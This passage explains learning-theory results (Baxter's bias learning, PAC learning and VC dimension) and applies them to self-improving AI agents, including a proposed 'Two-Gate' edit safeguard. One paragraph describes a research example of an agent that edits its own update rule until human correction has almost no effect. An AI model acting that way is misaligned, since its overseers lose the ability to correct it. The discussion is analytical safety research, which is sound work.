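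Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, the chosen set will very probably contain good models for new tasks too. More exactly, the average error of its best models on new tasks will exceed the average on the training examples by at most a small amount ε.

The bound is easiest to read for a neural network whose first layers compute k features that all tasks share. These layers have W adjustable weights, and each task adds a small output layer of its own. The number of examples needed per task is then of the order of

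k + W/n

Each task needs enough examples to learn its own output layer, but the tasks share the burden of supplying the examples needed to learn the common features. The table shows this for 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
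| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

The omitted factors are large. One version of the bound multiplies these numbers by more than 95,000 to keep errors within 10 percentage points of the training figures. The rate at which the numbers fall is more reliable, because Baxter proved that, for networks whose units are either on or off, any algorithm given far fewer examples will fail on some set of tasks.

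The table covers only the tasks the learner trains on. The guarantee that the features work on new tasks also requires on the order of W training tasks, here 10,000. A new task then needs only about 10 examples, again leaving out the factors. Baxter could not prove that so many training tasks are necessary, and an experiment suggests that they are not. Features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights.

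### When the tasks have nothing in common

Suppose 100 tasks each need 10 features that are useless for the other 99, so the shared layers must compute 1,000 features. If each group of 10 needs 10,000 weights, W is a million and k + W/n is 11,000 examples per task. That is slightly more than the 10,010 needed to learn one task alone, so sharing doesn't help. If the designer keeps the network small instead, no setting of its weights will suit most of the tasks. The theorem still holds, but it implies only that errors on new tasks will be about as high as those in training.

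The guarantee also no longer holds if later tasks come from a different environment. It therefore does not cover the experiments with adaptive Levin search and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, whose designers ordered the tasks deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

Even within one environment, the result concerns the average error across tasks. If the best models in the chosen set have an average error of 2 per cent, up to a fifth of the tasks may still have a best error of 10 per cent or more. The designer also has to choose the family of biases, which Baxter calls the *hyper-bias*, so the no-free-lunch problem applies to that choice too. Baxter argues that choosing the family is often much easier than choosing a single bias, because a designer can specify that some set of features should exist without knowing which features are useful.

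### PAC learning and VC dimension

Baxter's model extends *probably approximately correct (PAC) learning*. A class of models is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any risk δ, there is a number of examples that gives the learner a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a model within ε of the best one in the class. The same number has to work for every distribution of the data, which is why such guarantees are called *distribution-free*.

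Whether a class of yes-or-no models is learnable in this sense depends on its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Suppose each input is a number x, and a model answers "yes" wherever some polynomial in x is positive. Models that use polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points yes, no, yes, because a polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. For polynomials of degree up to r, the VC dimension is r + 1.

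With m examples and a VC dimension of d, the true error of every model in the class exceeds its training error by at most

√((32/m) × (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100,000 examples and a δ of 5 per cent, this is about 10 percentage points for polynomials of degree 1 and 31 points for degree 30. For degree 1,000 it is more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A low training error is therefore good evidence only if the class is small relative to the data.

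### Agents that can enlarge their own model class

In Baxter's model, the family of biases is fixed. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers agents that can add to this family and distinguishes five kinds of self-modification.

| What the agent changes | Example | Effect on the models it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A different optimiser or learning rate | None, if the model class stays the same |
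| Representation | Higher powers of x as features | Can add models |
| Architecture | More layers, or a component that selects tools | Can add models |
| Substrate | A machine with a different kind of memory | Usually none, but too little memory can prevent learning |
| Metacognition | A new rule for which edits to consider | Can exclude models |

The agent adopts a modification only if it can prove from its evidence that the modification immediately raises its utility. This rule resembles the Gödel machine's but is short-sighted, because the agent compares a modification only with making no change, whereas the Gödel machine compares a rewrite with continuing to search for a better one.

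The main theorem is that the distribution-free guarantee still holds if and only if all the models the agent could ever reach by following this rule, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

The proof that a finite dimension is enough uses the bound above. If all reachable models together have a VC dimension of K, then a large enough sample makes training error a reliable estimate of true error for all of them at once. This includes the agent's final model, whichever edits it makes and in whatever order.

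For the other direction, suppose the dimension is infinite. Then for any number of examples m, there are 2m points that the reachable models can label in every possible way. Let the data consist of these points, all equally likely, with each point's label set by a coin flip. After m examples, the agent has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest. On average it mislabels at least a quarter of all the points, although some reachable model labels every point correctly. This holds for every m, so no number of examples is enough.

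The limit must apply to the classes taken together, because limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough. Suppose each class the agent can adopt contains a single model, and so has a VC dimension of 0. If there is such a class for every possible labelling, an agent that chooses its class after seeing the data can fit any labelling of the data.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that an agent can lose the guarantee by following its utility. For example, an agent with 100 training examples could raise its utility by switching to polynomials of degree 99, which can match any labels on 100 different points. However, they assume that utility includes a bonus that always grows with capacity, so the agent unsurprisingly keeps adding capacity. Benchmark scores contain no such bonus. The result shows that a self-improving agent can ruin its own ability to learn, but not that such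 agents tend to do so.

### A margin and a cap

The proposed safeguard, called Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if it passes two tests:

1. **Margin.** The new model's error on held-out data is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between held-out error and true error, and τ is the improvement the designer requires.
2. **Cap.** The new models belong to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a limit that may rise with the amount of data.

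Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point, so an edit must lower the held-out error by 5 points, for example from 30 to 25 per cent. The old model's true error is then at least 28 per cent and the new one's is at most 27, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 1 point. If the agent starts with a true error of 30 per cent and the best model under the cap has one of 10 per cent, the agent can make at most 20 such edits.

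The cap lets the agent reuse the same held-out data repeatedly because ε covers every model in the family at once. The Statistical Gödel Machine has no such cap and instead reserves part of its error budget for each new test.

The VC bound above would require about 39 million held-out examples for an ε of 2 points with polynomials of degree 30. Sharper bounds would reduce this number, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

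One version of the paper describes two small simulations on artificial data. In the first, the agent could raise the degree of a polynomial model step by step to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 held-out ones. The simulation replaces the large constant in the VC bound with 0.10, but an edit must still lower the held-out error by at least 15 percentage points. Because 35 per cent of the labels are flipped, even a perfect model would be only about 15 points better than a coin toss. The required margin therefore allows hardly any edits, and it protects the agent mainly by preventing changes. The cap of 31 adds little, because polynomials of degree 30 in one variable, the highest degree the agent can reach, have a VC dimension of 31.

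The second simulation keeps the model class fixed and stops training when the step sizes add up to 2.5. At the initial step size of 0.01, this takes 250 steps, compared with 50,000 for the agent without a limit. Such a limit is a form of early stopping, a long-established way to prevent overfitting. The case for Two-Gate therefore rests much more on its proof than on these simulations.

### Large networks and the worst case

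The theorem requires a guarantee for every possible distribution, including the coin-flip labels in the proof, but real data rarely have such random labels. Large neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, so VC bounds give no useful guarantee for them, yet they generalise well. Goldblum and colleagues found that trained networks can greatly compress the labels of real datasets, which suggests that the networks generalise partly because the data have simple structure and the networks are biased towards it.

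Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this objection. They accept that a single oversized model may generalise well, but argue that an agent which expands its capacity over many edits accumulates risk that "no implicit bias can reliably rescue".

They give no proof of this, and their theorem does not support it. The theorem depends only on which models the agent can reach, so it gives the same result whether the agent reaches a model in one large change or a hundred small ones. If a large network avoids the worst-case result because real data are not the worst case, an agent that reached that network gradually could avoid it too. An agent that keeps choosing edits by the same test scores may come to fit those tests, but that is a reason for the margin on held-out data whether or not capacity grows.

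The theorem also does not rule out the opposite danger, that an agent discards every good model, because its guarantee compares the agent only with the best model in the class it ends up with. A later paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), uses the capacity limit to argue that a self-modifying agent may behave well and yet become impossible to correct. In one of its examples, an agent learns from both task reward and human correction, and gradually edits its update rule until correction has almost no effect. This danger is plausible, but a cap on capacity would not prevent it. An agent that can reach only one model has a VC dimension of 0, which is within any cap, yet feedback cannot change what it does.

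### Do existing agents meet the conditions?

Any agent with a fixed limit on the size of its program meets the capacity condition, because the VC dimension of a finite set of models is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. The 1997 version of incremental self-improvement had 50 program cells, each holding one of seven numbers, so it had 7⁵⁰ possible programs and a VC dimension of at most 140. For a coding agent with a fixed language model and a scaffold of at most 50 kilobytes, the VC dimension is at most about 400,000, ignoring randomness in the model's answers. That bound is far too large for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks to guarantee anything, so in practice the ratio of capacity to data matters more than whether capacity is finite.

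The assumptions about data are harder to meet, because the theorem requires independent examples from one unchanging distribution. In incremental self-improvement, the tasks changed as the system learned, and a learner's moves in a maze affect what it sees next. SWE-bench tasks come from 12 software projects, so they are neither independent nor a random sample of future programming work.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses neither gate, and it reuses the same tasks to choose which agents to modify. Its gain on Polyglot was smaller on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search. A margin on held-out data guards against this kind of gap. The Statistical Gödel Machine comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it fixes each candidate before drawing new examples to test it. Its guarantee therefore doesn't depend on VC dimension, but it has to collect new data for every edit it considers.
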